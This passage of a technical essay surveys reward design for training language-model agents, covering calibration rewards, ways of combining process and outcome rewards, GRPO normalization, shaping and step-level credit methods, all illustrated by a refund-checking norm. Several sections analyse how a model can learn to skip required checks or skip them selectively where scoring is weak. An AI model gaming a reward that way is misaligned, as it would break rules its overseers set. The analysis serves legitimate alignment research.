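The Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question the model had trained on, but lowered accuracy by about one point. On other datasets, confidence was still off by an average of 21 percentage points. The model sometimes also gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty, without changing its training, reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses a model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

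A confidence level can be perfectly calibrated and still not be a useful limitation. Suppose that 5 percent of parents who ask about a fever medicine have already given their child another product with the same ingredient, and that the dose is unsafe for those children and safe for the rest. "I'm 95 percent confident that this dose is safe" is then calibrated across all the parents, but it doesn't mention that each parent could find out whether the dose is safe for her child by reading the label of any other product she has given.

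If the answer key contains only the correct dose for the child's weight, a model can earn nearly full marks under the Brier reward by giving that dose with 99 percent confidence and never mentioning other medicines. To teach the model to state this limitation, the developer has to score it separately. Paired training questions would work here, as they do for a missing order number. The parent says in one version that the child has had no other medicine, and doesn't mention it in the other. *FaithMed*'s low scores for reviewing the final decision suggest that such training may improve the behaviour only partly.

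## Combining process reward with outcome reward

A developer who scores required conduct separately from the outcome still has to combine the two scores into one training signal. The rule for combining them determines how much task success the model will give up to behave as required.

### The price of a norm

Suppose a model completes 85 percent of refunds when it skips the order check and 80 percent when it makes the check, because the extra step sometimes times out or the customer leaves (the numbers are invented). If a completed refund earns 1, skipping earns 0.85 on average and checking earns 0.80. A bonus of $b$ for the check raises the second figure to $0.80 + b$, so checking is worthwhile only if

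$$b > 0.85 - 0.80 = 0.05$$

Following the norm lowers the outcome reward by 0.05. If the check raised the success rate, it would increase the outcome reward instead, and outcome reward alone could teach the model to check.

The reward lost by checking can vary between tasks. If checking lowers the outcome reward by 0.10 in half of all refunds and by nothing in the other half, the average loss is still 0.05. But with a bonus of 0.06, a model that can tell the two halves apart will check only where it loses no outcome reward. Scoring errors also raise the bonus a developer needs. If a judge credits 90 percent of real checks and 10 percent of missing ones, checking raises the expected bonus by only $0.8b$, so $b$ has to exceed 0.0625 to offset a loss of 0.05.

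Without a bonus for checking, a model checks only as often as the rest of the reward makes it worthwhile. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained three models to use tools safely, with the option of writing an explicit safety check before acting. The reward combined a judge's preference between whole attempts, points for correct format and a penalty for long turns, but gave nothing for the check itself. On a test with harmful and harmless tasks, the three trained models wrote the check in 72, 30.5 and 0.1 percent of turns.

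The check helped the first model, which refused 87 percent of harmful tasks, compared with 59 percent for a version trained without it. The third model refused 89 percent but hardly ever wrote the check. That is a good result if the developer wants only safe behaviour, but not if an auditor requires a written check before every risky action.

### Four ways to combine the scores

Let $O$ be 1 if the refund succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $C$ be 1 if the model checked the order and 0 if it did not. The same success rates lead to different behaviour under each rule:

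| Rule | What training maximizes | Best behaviour for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Average of $O + bC$ | Check if $b > 0.05$ |
| Gate on the process reward | Average of $O(1 + bC)$ | Check if $0.80(1+b) > 0.85$, so $b > 0.0625$ |
| Gate on the outcome reward | Average of $O \times C$ | Always check |
| Strict priority for success | Average of $O$, with $C$ to break ties | Never check |
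| Strict priority for the check | Average of $C$, with $O$ to break ties | Always check |
| Constraint | Average of $O$, with an average $C$ of at least 0.95 | Check in 95 percent of refunds |

With a bonus of 0.2, the weighted sum gives 0.2 to a failed attempt that checked and 1 to a successful attempt that did not, so a failure never scores above a success. But the sum still trains the model toward a lower success rate. Always checking succeeds 80% of the time and earns an average of 1.00 with the bonus, while never checking succeeds 85% of the time and earns 0.85.

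With the gate, a check earns no process reward if the refund fails. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, recommend a gate when one reward is much easier to earn than another. They found that a model may optimize the easy reward almost regardless of the weights, so they count it only when the harder reward reaches a threshold. If the two rewards conflict, this doesn't necessarily force the model to maximize the more important reward first, although they say it does. With a bonus of 0.2, checking earns 0.96 under the gate, so training still favors it even though it lowers the success rate by five percentage points.

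Gating the outcome reward makes sense when a norm is so important that a refund without the check shouldn't count as a success. It works like the gate that gave a call to the wrong tool no credit for correct parameter values. Its weakness appears early in training, when the model may rarely check. If the model checks in only 2 percent of attempts and succeeds in 80 percent of those, about 88 percent of groups of eight attempts will contain no rewarded attempt, and the model will learn nothing from those groups.

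Strict priority ignores how much the check lowers the success rate. If success comes first, a drop of even a tenth of a percentage point rules out the check. If the check comes first, the model should make it even if the success rate falls to 10 percent. Developers also have to estimate success rates from samples, and the estimates rarely tie exactly, so a rule that uses the check only to break ties would hardly ever use it.

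### Letting training find the price

With a constraint, the developer chooses the required rate of checking and lets the penalty adjust. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the standard method, a Lagrangian, which for the refund is

$$L = \text{average } O + \lambda\,(\text{average } C - d)$$

where $d$ is the required rate and $\lambda$ is a multiplier of at least 0. Training adjusts the policy to raise $L$ and adjusts $\lambda$ to lower it. After each batch, $\lambda$ changes by

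$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(d - \text{measured rate of checking})\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the change. Suppose $d$ is 0.95, $\eta$ is 0.1, and the model checks 20 percent of refunds. One update raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.075, which is already above the price. The model starts to check more often, and once it passes 95 percent, $\lambda$ falls again. If the process settles, $\lambda$ ends up near 0.05, so the developer doesn't have to know the price in advance.

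If no policy can reach the required rate, $\lambda$ keeps growing until success has a negligible effect on training. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), which applies the method to GRPO, therefore normalizes the multipliers so that a constraint can dominate training without making it unstable. The mathematical guarantee in *Stepwise Alignment* also assumes that some policy can satisfy every constraint by a margin, which is impossible when the required rate is 100 percent.

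A constraint on the average also lets the model choose which 5 percent of refunds to leave unchecked. It will do best by skipping the checks that most reduce success, which could include checks on the largest refunds. The developer can set a separate rate for refunds above a certain amount.

### How normalization changes the size of a bonus

GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so the size of the bonus can have no effect. Suppose all four attempts at a refund succeed and two checked the order. With a bonus of 0.2, the rewards are 1.2, 1.2, 1 and 1. Their mean is 1.1 and their standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are +1 for the attempts that checked and −1 for the others. With a bonus of 0.02, the mean is 1.01 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are still +1 and −1.

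A bonus smaller than the outcome reward lost by checking can therefore still teach the model to check. With the 0.02 bonus, groups of four attempts, and a model that currently checks half the time, all four attempts succeed in about 46 percent of groups. In those groups, the bonus alone determines the advantages. Averaged over all groups, these all-success groups push the model towards checking about nine times as strongly as the lower success rate of checking pushes it away.

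The same bonus also has different effects in different groups. In the group above, a bonus of 0.2 creates a gap in advantage of 2 between a checked success and an unchecked one. If one of the two attempts that checked fails, the gap shrinks to 0.52. All-success groups become more common as the model improves, so a fixed bonus gains influence during training.

To keep the chosen size, a developer can normalize the two signals separately and then apply a weight $w$:

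$$A = A_{\text{outcome}} + w\,A_{\text{process}}$$

In the all-success group, the outcome advantages are 0 and the totals are $+w$ and $-w$. A weight of 0.2 now has ten times the effect of a weight of 0.02. *FaithMed* combined its signals this way, with a weight of 0.05. For the model that checks half the time, the pushes for and against checking cancel out at a weight of about 0.05. This weight depends on how often the model checks, because normalization magnifies the advantages of rare behaviour. If the model checks in only one attempt in four, that attempt's process advantage is 1.73 instead of 1.

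Liu and colleagues normalize each reward separately, then rescale the totals over the whole training batch so that adding rewards doesn't enlarge the updates. They compared three methods on tool calls with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rewarding both correct calls and correct format. Over five runs, their method scored higher on both rewards than ordinary GRPO. The third method was GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, a change that would preserve the difference between bonuses of 0.2 and 0.02. It matched their method's gains in correctness, but its format reward failed to converge.

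Normalizing each reward separately doesn't resolve a conflict between them. Suppose two attempts succeed without checking and a third checks but fails. The normalized outcome and process rewards are then exact opposites. Liu and colleagues give this pattern as a case where their method preserves a difference that GRPO loses, but the two rewards cancel if they are weighted equally. Otherwise, training favours the one with the larger weight. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects more generally that adding separately normalized advantages still implicitly weights rewards that may conflict.

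### Process reward for successes only or failures only

Some methods apply the process score to only some of the attempts. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, compare process scores among the correct attempts and give the wrong ones a process advantage of 0. They add this to the ordinary outcome advantage. In the *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) project, the Agents-A1 team at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory did the reverse for agents that call tools:

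$$A_i = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + 0.5\,[\text{attempt } i \text{ failed}]\,A_i^{\text{process}}$$

The bracket equals 1 for a failed attempt and 0 for a successful one. The process score is the share of rubric criteria the attempt met, and the team normalizes it across failed attempts only.

Here is what the two methods do to a group with one refund attempt of each kind, if the process score records only whether the model checked the order. The first column of numbers adds a bonus of 0.2 before normalization, for comparison:

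| Attempt | Bonus added to the outcome reward | Process score among successes | Process score among failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded and checked | +1.18 | +2 | +1 |
| Succeeded without checking | +0.78 | 0 | +1 |
| Failed but checked | −0.78 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Failed without checking | −1.18 | −1 | −1.5 |

The Agents-A1 team argues that a successful attempt has already met every criterion, so rewarding its process would count the success twice. Failed attempts differ in how close they came. Suppose a task has four criteria, one attempt succeeds, and three failures meet three, two and one of the criteria. Outcome reward alone gives all three failures an advantage of −0.58. Adding the process reward changes their advantages to +0.03, −0.58 and −1.19, so training slightly reinforces the near miss and discourages the worst attempt more strongly. If every attempt fails, only the process reward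 provides a training signal.

The argument works for progress scores because a successful attempt must include every step the task needs, but it doesn't work for a required check that the task can succeed without. In the last column of the table, the lucky refund gets the same +1 as the careful one. If all four attempts succeed, all four advantages are 0, however many skipped the check.

A developer can fix this by including the check in the definition of success. An unchecked refund then counts as a failure, but the process score can still give the model partial credit for finding the right order.

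The team's results don't show how much the failure-only term helped. Its tool-using model rose from 32.5 to 82.5 percent on $\tau^2$-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, but the training combined imitation with reinforcement learning. The paper also lists an official score of 81.2 percent for the starting model, which the team itself measured at 32.5 percent.

Tan and colleagues' method suits the refund norm better. If all four attempts succeed, those that checked get a positive advantage and those that skipped the check get a negative one. But in the table, a failed attempt gets −1 whether or not it checked, so a check followed by a timeout earns no credit.

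The evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics. A judge with access to a reference solution scored each correct attempt's reasoning as 0, 0.5 or 1. With a 7-billion-parameter model, peak accuracy on a set of Olympiad problems was 46.3 percent with outcome reward alone, 46.7 percent when Tan and colleagues multiplied the two scores before normalizing, and 51.3 percent with their method. Across five models, the method scored higher in 28 of 30 comparisons. One likely reason is that it still gives a training signal after a model has learned most of the tasks. Under outcome reward alone, the share of attempts with an advantage of 0, and therefore no signal, rose from about 40 to 69 percent during training. The judge scored whether the reasoning was sound, which often helps with later problems, so the gains may not carry over to a check that takes extra work.

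### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a developer can add without changing the best policy. They start with a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number assigned to each situation $s$. The extra reward for moving from situation $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ is

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

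where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over an attempt with $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the potential is 0 when the attempt ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. Every attempt at a task begins in the same situation, so the extra reward changes every policy's total by the same amount, and the same policies are best with or without it. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any extra reward without this form, there are environments where it changes which policy is best.

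For the customer with two orders, asking about the colour of the headphones raises the chance of a correct refund from 60 to 95 percent. Let the potential be this chance and $\gamma$ be 1. Shaping adds 0.35 when the model asks and subtracts 0.95 at the end of the attempt, for a total of −0.60. A model that guesses without asking also gets −0.60 from shaping. With the outcome reward added, asking is better by 0.35, the same as without shaping. Shaping helps by giving the model feedback when it asks, rather than only after the refund succeeds or fails.

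Suppose the developer gives a potential of 0.2 to every situation in which the model has checked the order. The model gains 0.2 when it checks and loses it when the attempt ends. If checked and unchecked refunds succeed equally often, the model still has no reason to prefer one over the other. If checking lowers success from 0.85 to 0.80, skipping the check is still the best policy. The developer could leave out the final subtraction, but the 0.2 would then be an ordinary bonus. Shaping can therefore speed up learning, but it can't make up for success the model loses by following a norm.

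In GRPO, even the gain in speed depends on crediting each step separately. If the developer sums each attempt's shaping rewards before normalization, every attempt at the task gets the same extra amount, and subtracting the group's mean removes it.

Progress scores based on the policy's own chance of success also give no credit for a check that leaves that chance unchanged. One such score is the policy's advantage function, which measures how much better an action does than the policy's average from that point. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that this function can serve as an optimal process reward.

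### Redistributing the outcome's credit

Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, keep the outcome advantage of an attempt and change only how much each turn receives. If $A_i$ is the advantage of attempt $i$, turn $t$ gets

$$\tilde{A}_{it} = A_i\,w_{it}$$

where the weights $w_{it}$ are positive and average 1 over the attempt. An attempt with an advantage of +0.6 and weights of 1.3, 1.0 and 0.7 gives its three turns +0.78, +0.60 and +0.42.

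To choose the weights, a language model extracts guidance from successful attempts at the same task and keeps the parts that apply to the attempt in question. The policy then recalculates the probability of each action given the guidance. If the guidance makes an action more probable, that action gets more of the credit in an attempt with a positive advantage and less of the blame in one with a negative advantage.

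This method scored an average of 10.6 percentage points higher than GRPO across three small models on household tasks, question answering by search and online shopping, with gains ranging from 1.2 to 27.4 points. On the household tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model succeeded 28.1 percent of the time when trained on a similar process signal without the outcome reward, compared with 74.2 percent for GRPO and 86.3 percent for the combination. Some rival methods that also used extra information during training matched or beat it on some tests.

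This is good evidence that process information can help an agent finish its tasks. But because the weights are positive, when a successful attempt has a positive advantage, so does every turn in it. An unchecked refund in that attempt may get less credit than the other steps, but never a penalty. If all attempts succeed, $A_i$ is 0, and so is the advantage of every turn.

### A task where process rewards failed

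*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, the study whose step scores gave no useful signal, also tried several ways of combining them with outcome reward, and none worked. The three models had to work out an answer from a set of premises, or decline if the premises were insufficient, as they were in half the problems. One design applied the outcome reward only to the final answer and the process reward only to the reasoning. Another rewarded the reasoning with a weighted combination of the two.

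With outcome reward alone, all three models learned to answer "Unknown" to every linear algebra problem. They scored 50 percent overall, with no correct answers on the solvable half. Adding a correct worked solution to every group of attempts helped, because the model then always had a good example to learn from. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 99.3 percent with this change, but the 3-billion and 0.6-billion-parameter models reached only 65.7 and 60.6 percent. Starting with easier problems also helped the two larger models.

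One possible explanation is that these models almost never solved the problems before training, whereas Tan and colleagues' method compares attempts that are already correct. Scoring steps can't reinforce a full derivation that the model never produces. The study doesn't give separate results for each process-reward design, so it's hard to tell how close any of them came to working. The largest model had only 3 billion parameters, and larger models might have solved enough problems before training to learn from their correct attempts.

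### What theory says about learning from outcomes alone

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that learning from outcome rewards is statistically no harder than learning from process rewards, up to a factor that grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the number of steps. Twice as many steps might require four or eight times as many examples, for instance. The theorem assumes that the training data cover enough of the relevant situations. The paper suggests that any gap between the two methods in experiments probably comes from weaknesses in the algorithms.

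A polynomial factor can still be large. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, calculates that a verifier learning to judge individual steps needs about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples if it sees only the outcomes of chains with $n$ steps. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. The proof uses a set of step-by-step generators that succeed equally often but have their weak point at different hidden steps, so outcomes alone can't show which step is weak. The thesis presents its result as compatible with the earlier theorem, since $n/\ln n$ grows more slowly than $n$.

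In experiments, some of process reward's advantage over outcome reward comes from mistaken outcome labels. Lightman and colleagues used a large process reward model to label solutions for training smaller ones. In one condition it labelled every step, and in another only whether the whole solution was correct. Whole-solution labels worked noticeably better than checking the final answer, because a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Step labels worked better than either at every amount of data. A fair estimate of what step labels add therefore has to compare them with accurate whole-solution labels.

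*The Critical Horizon* (2026) states the assumption that learning from outcomes alone can distinguish valid steps from invalid ones only if they lead to different success rates. In the refund example, the success rate is 80 percent with checking and 85 percent without it. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 900 attempts of each kind, and the result would favor skipping the check.

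The developer therefore has to label the check, but doesn't need to label all the other steps. *The Critical Horizon* also defines partial supervision, in which the learner gets step labels only at regular intervals. A shop could adapt this by labelling only the refund calls and using the outcome reward to train the model on the rest of the task.

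## Giving credit to the right step

A developer who labels the refund call knows which step broke the norm, but the training algorithm may still spread the penalty over the whole attempt. In the opening section's group of four refund attempts, a reward for the order check alone gave the two careful attempts an advantage of +1 and the two guesses −1. This is one of the attempts that skipped the check, which should have come at step 3 (the token counts are invented):

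| Step | Action | Tokens | Penalty on the whole attempt | Local penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the customer's account | 60 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | Lists her recent orders | 40 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | Refunds the newer order without opening it | 50 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | Records the refund in the shop's log | 50 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | Tells her when the money will arrive | 100 | −1 | 0 |

A penalty on the whole attempt makes all 300 tokens less likely, and 250 of them belong to the four sound steps.

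Part of this damage cancels out. If all four attempts look up the account in the same words, that step gets +1 twice and −1 twice, which adds up to zero. But if this attempt has an unusually clear closing message, training makes that message less likely because of a fault two steps earlier. Such errors mostly average out over many groups, so their main effect is to add noise, and longer trajectories have more of it.

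A local penalty avoids this noise if the judge assigns it to the right step. If the judge assigns it to step 4 instead, training discourages record-keeping but not the unchecked refund. The penalty also covers 50 tokens instead of 300, so the developer may have to increase its weight. *FaithMed*'s results with separate step scores suggest that the potential gain is considerable.

### What to compare a step with

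To turn step scores into advantages, the developer has to choose which other steps to compare them with.

The simplest choice is to pool every step from every attempt at the task. Suppose each of the four attempts has five steps, the two unchecked refunds score −1, and the other 18 steps score 0. The mean is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the unchecked refunds get an advantage of −3 and every other step gets +0.33, including any padding. If the developer instead gives +1 for checking the order by opening it, the two checks get +3 and the other 18 steps get −0.33, whether they are unchecked refunds or account lookups.

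The algorithm can also compare steps at the same position in different attempts. This works if the careful attempts open the order at step 3, where the others issue the refund. But if one careful attempt starts by asking for an email address, the rest of its steps each come one position later. Its third step is then listing the orders, which the algorithm compares with issuing the refund.

Comparing steps from similar situations avoids this problem. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 method that does this, group-in-group policy optimization (GiGPO). GiGPO looks for anchor states, situations that recur across attempts at a task, and compares the actions the model took from each one. This comparison gives each action a step-level advantage, which GiGPO adds to the usual advantage for the whole attempt. In the refund example, the anchor state could be "two orders listed,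 neither opened". GiGPO would then compare opening an order with issuing a refund from that state, even if the two actions had different step numbers.

The definition of "similar" can be too strict or too loose. Two conversations rarely contain exactly the same text, so exact matching may leave most steps with nothing to compare them to. Loose matching can group different situations together. Suppose the customer has already named the order in some attempts but not in others. If the grouping ignores this, immediate refunds may look good because they worked when the order was named, and training will also encourage them when the model has to guess which order to refund.

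The results in *TRCA* suggest that the value of anchor states depends on the task. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, GiGPO succeeded 86.7 percent of the time and GRPO 77.9 percent. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, GiGPO did worse, with 65.0 percent against GRPO's 71.4 percent. A 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. This may be because household states recur in a more comparable form than shopping pages do, but the experiments don't test this.

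If all four attempts issue the refund from the anchor state without checking, local comparison gives no signal, just as GRPO gives none when all rewards are equal. The developer then needs to add either a penalty that doesn't depend on the group or an example in which the model opens the order.

### DRACO: moving credit to the steps a judge cites

If a judge can explain which steps decided its verdict on an attempt, comparing steps directly is unnecessary. Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) use these explanations in *DRACO* to divide an attempt's advantage among its steps. They trained agents on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps for tasks such as playing music and sending payments, without using information about whether the agent completed the task.

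A judge, GPT-5.4, writes criteria for each task from the instructions and the sampled attempts. For a task about approving payment requests, one criterion was "Checks funding before approval", which is close to the refund norm. The judge reads each finished attempt, marks every criterion as passed, failed or not applicable, and cites the steps that justify the mark. The method then drops any criterion that no attempt failed.

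If an attempt passes $p$ criteria and fails $f$, its reward is $(p-f)/(p+f)$. GRPO turns the rewards in the group into an advantage $A$ for each attempt, and DRACO divides this among the steps:

1. The quality $Q_j$ of step $j$ is the share of the criteria citing it that the attempt passed. A step that no criterion cites gets the average quality of the cited steps.
2. The weight $w_j$ is $Q_j$ if $A$ is zero or positive and $1-Q_j$ if $A$ is negative. Good steps therefore get more of a reward, and bad steps get more of a penalty.
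3. Every token in step $j$ gets the advantage

$$a_j = A \cdot \frac{N\,w_j}{n_j \sum_k w_k}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of tokens in the step and $N$ is the number in all steps. Multiplying both sides by $n_j$ gives the total for the step, $A\,N\,w_j / \sum_k w_k$, which is a share of the attempt's total that depends only on the weights. If the model doubles the length of a step, the step's share stays the same, but each token gets less of it.

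Suppose the five-step refund attempt is judged on four criteria. It passes "finds the customer's orders" (citing steps 1 and 2), "refunds the full price" (step 3) and "says when the money will arrive" (step 5). It fails "issues no refund before opening the order" (step 3). The average quality of the cited steps is 0.875, so step 4 gets that value:

| Step | Quality | Share if the attempt's advantage is negative | Share if it is positive |
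|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 80% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.875 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 1 | 0% | 23% |

With $A = -1$, the 300 tokens share a total of −300. The unchecked refund receives −240 of this, or −4.8 per token, compared with −1 per token in ordinary GRPO. Step 4, which is sound but uncited, receives the remaining −60.

The last column shows a problem with using this method to enforce a norm of conduct. The attempt passed three of the four criteria, so it may well beat the group's average and have a positive advantage. Step 3 is then still rewarded, though less than the other steps. At worst, if only the failed criterion cited it, the step would get 0. DRACO never reverses the sign of an attempt's advantage, which protects good attempts from a mistaken judge but also means that an unchecked refund in an otherwise good attempt isn't penalized. A developer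 who wants to penalize the refund has to add a separate penalty.

Gandhi and colleagues tested the two parts of the method, task-specific criteria and step credit, with a 27-billion-parameter model. These are the percentages of tasks it completed in AppWorld's normal and challenge tests, as checked by programs:

| Criteria | Credit | Normal | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 69.4 | 49.7 |
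| The same for all tasks | Whole attempt | 81.1 | 60.5 |
| The same for all tasks | By step | 81.9 | 59.4 |
| Written for each task | Whole attempt | 82.1 | 59.3 |
| Written for each task | By step | 85.3 | 61.5 |

With criteria written for each task, step credit added 3.2 points on the normal test and 2.2 on the challenge test. With fixed criteria, it added 0.8 points on the normal test but lowered the challenge score by 1.1. Gandhi and colleagues explain that the fixed criteria soon became too easy. When all the verdicts citing steps in an attempt are passes, every step has the same quality, so the judge's citations make no difference. By the last quarter of training, this kind of agreement meant that step credit could not distinguish between steps in 92 percent of attempts with fixed criteria and 57 percent with task-specific ones. The paper treats such an update as identical to ordinary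 GRPO, but its formula still gives every step an equal total, so each token in a short step has more weight in the update.

The score for each setting averages three late checkpoints from one training run, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between runs. Differences of one or two points could be chance. Training on random rewards also raised the normal score to 74.0 percent, so some of the 15.9-point gain over the untrained model may not come from the criteria. On a separate test of simulated bank customer service, step credit raised success only from 19.7 to 20.4 percent. GPT-5.4 was the judge in training, and it also played the customer and judged the results in this test.

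Gandhi and colleagues also acknowledge that better task scores don't prove that the credit reached the right steps. The median step was cited by only one criterion, so a single wrong citation can determine the quality assigned to it. The clearest evidence about conduct comes from a fixed criterion that requires the agent to protect passwords and other secrets. The untrained model failed this criterion in 82 percent of attempts, and step credit helped more clearly here during training than on any other fixed criterion.

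### Scoring numbered steps, actions and evidence

Three other methods add a local score to the outcome advantage instead of dividing up an existing one. Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards (SRaR), from Xie and colleagues, attaches each criterion to a numbered reasoning step. Transition-wise Rubric Credit Assignment (TRCA) scores what each action changes. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores the new evidence that a research agent gets from each tool call.

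| Method | What gets the credit | What the method compares it with | Result without local credit | Result with local credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRaR, 8 billion parameters | The reasoning step that a criterion concerns | The step with the same number in other attempts | 69.0% on mathematics, with one rubric score per response | 72.5% |
| TRCA, 1.5 billion parameters | An action and its effect | Actions from similar situations | 65.0% on WebShop, with GiGPO | 78.4% |
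| Dr.Credit, 8 billion parameters | New support for a criterion | All tool turns in all attempts at the task | 58.2 on four research benchmarks, with GRPO | 61.7 |

Only SRaR compares two ways of giving the model credit for rubric scores. TRCA and Dr.Credit also give the learner information that their baselines lack, so we can't attribute their gains entirely to giving credit locally.

SRaR has separate items for standard good practice, known errors and exceptional insights. Good practice and insights add to a step's score, and errors subtract from it. Each kind has a fixed total, so a longer list of items can't dominate the reward. For each step number, the method normalizes the scores across attempts and adds the result to the outcome advantage. It works only if the model writes numbered steps, and accuracy fell to 67.9 percent without them.

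When Xie and colleagues removed normalization by position, average accuracy fell from 72.5 to 56.8 percent and the model began writing its solutions as a single step. Comparing steps by position is convenient in mathematics because the solutions were short, averaging 1.6 to 3.6 steps on the six benchmarks. But in a refund conversation, the method could miss the fault completely. If one attempt issues an unchecked refund at its third step, and it is the only attempt with a criterion attached to that step, the step's rubric advantage is 0.

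SRaR improved a 32-billion-parameter model by 2.8 points, compared with 3.6 for the smaller model. The smaller model gained more on benchmarks with longer solutions, as expected if local credit matters more when there are more steps. The larger model didn't follow this pattern, gaining 6.6 points on the benchmark with the shortest solutions and 0.8 on the one with the longest. The improvement in fully correct reasoning reported earlier is also based on very few attempts. The reasoning was fully correct in 10 of 29 attempts without step credit and 14 of 30 with it.

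TRCA addresses the shortage of successful attempts early in training. In a sample from its 1.5-billion-parameter model, 96.5 percent of attempts failed and 85.6 percent of groups contained no success. Human annotators and a language model still found a useful signal, such as validity or some progress, in 72.2 percent of the actions in failed attempts.

Before training starts, a language model writes three kinds of items for each type of task. Evidence items reward actions that reveal relevant facts, execution items reward actions that complete part of the task, and invalidity items penalize actions that the environment can't carry out. Training then applies these items to the observed effects of actions without calling a judge. One part of the reward, $r^F$, counts an item every time an action satisfies it. Another, $r^B$, counts a positive item only the first time. The step reward is

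$$r = 0.2\,r^F + 0.8\,r^B$$

If an evidence item is worth 0.25, an agent earns 0.25 the first time it satisfies the item and 0.05 each time it does so again. Opening the same order five more times would earn as much as finding another item worth 0.25. When Zhang and colleagues used only $r^B$, success on ALFWorld fell from 92.0 to 88.3 percent, so the small repeated reward seems to help.

TRCA's results for ALFWorld and WebShop are averages over three training runs. On WebShop, the 7-billion-parameter model also scored higher with TRCA than with GiGPO, at 83.8 percent against 72.8. On search questions, TRCA's margin over GiGPO was 3.3 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 1.2 points for the larger model.

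The three kinds of items don't cover actions that are possible but forbidden. An unchecked refund is a valid tool call and completes part of the task, so it would get credit for execution and no penalty for invalidity. The shop would need a fourth kind of item for calls that break a rule.

Dr.Credit keeps a record of the support an agent has found for each criterion. When the agent visits a page, a judge compares it with this record and scores each criterion 0 for nothing new, 0.2 for partial new support or 0.5 for valuable new evidence. The credit for the page is the sum of these scores, capped at 1. In the medicines case, a page that lists an interaction could receive 0.5, while a second page with the same fact would receive 0.

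Without the record, average scores on three benchmarks fell by 3.0 points, because a useful page could earn credit again for support that the agent already had. Scores fell by 2.3 points when the tool turns received only process credit, and by 3.5 when those turns received only outcome credit. The turn that writes the final report always kept its outcome reward. All these comparisons use one small model, and the same judge scored both the evidence and the final report during training. The judge may have rewarded searches for material that it scored highly in reports, whether or not another reader would find that material useful.

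### Penalizing a check that never happened

Training can only change the probability of tokens the model wrote, so it can't directly penalize a check the model omitted. In the refund case, the penalty has to fall on the refund call, which the model should have made only after the check.

The wording of a criterion affects whether a judge finds this step. "Issues no refund before opening the order" gives the judge an action to cite. Suppose the failed criterion in the DRACO example were "opens the order" and the judge cited nothing, since the model never opened it. The criterion would still lower the attempt's reward, but the judge would have cited steps only for passed criteria, so every step would have a quality of 1. If the attempt's advantage were negative, every weight would then be 0. The method returns to ordinary GRPO in that case, so the penalty would again spread over all 300 tokens.

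The deadline in a written norm determines which step should be penalized. In the medicines example, that step is the first statement about whether the combination is safe. If the customer must receive a notice before the conversation ends, that step is the action that ends the conversation.

The case of the child's fever medicine is harder because the model may state the limits after the dose, as long as both are in the same message. Penalizing the sentence that gives the dose would make the model less likely to give a correct dose. The mistake is ending the message before stating the limits. A language model ends a message by producing a particular token, so the developer could penalize that token and reward the sentences in other attempts that state the limits.

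A penalty alone doesn't teach the model what to do instead. Suppose that, with two unopened orders in view, the model issues a refund 60 percent of the time, opens an order 20 percent, asks the customer 10 percent and gives up 10 percent. If training halves the refund rate and the other rates grow in proportion, the model will open an order 35 percent of the time but also give up 17.5 percent of the time. Comparing attempts from the same situation helps because opening an order can get a positive advantage while the unchecked refund gets a negative one.

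### Faults that show only later

Sometimes a mistaken step looks sound until its consequences appear. Suppose a customer has one order for black headphones and another for white ones, and says that the black pair is broken. At step 2 the model misreads this and writes down the order number for the white pair. At step 3 it opens that order and sees headphones, so at step 4 it issues the refund. Penalizing only the refund call would not correct the misreading at step 2.

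As one remedy, TRCA adds the rewards of later steps to each earlier step's reward. The misreading then receives the later penalty, but so does every other step before the refund. Later rewards can also offset the penalty, as when four steps worth 0.25 each cancel a fault worth −1. This is one reason some methods use an attempt's lowest step score instead of the sum.

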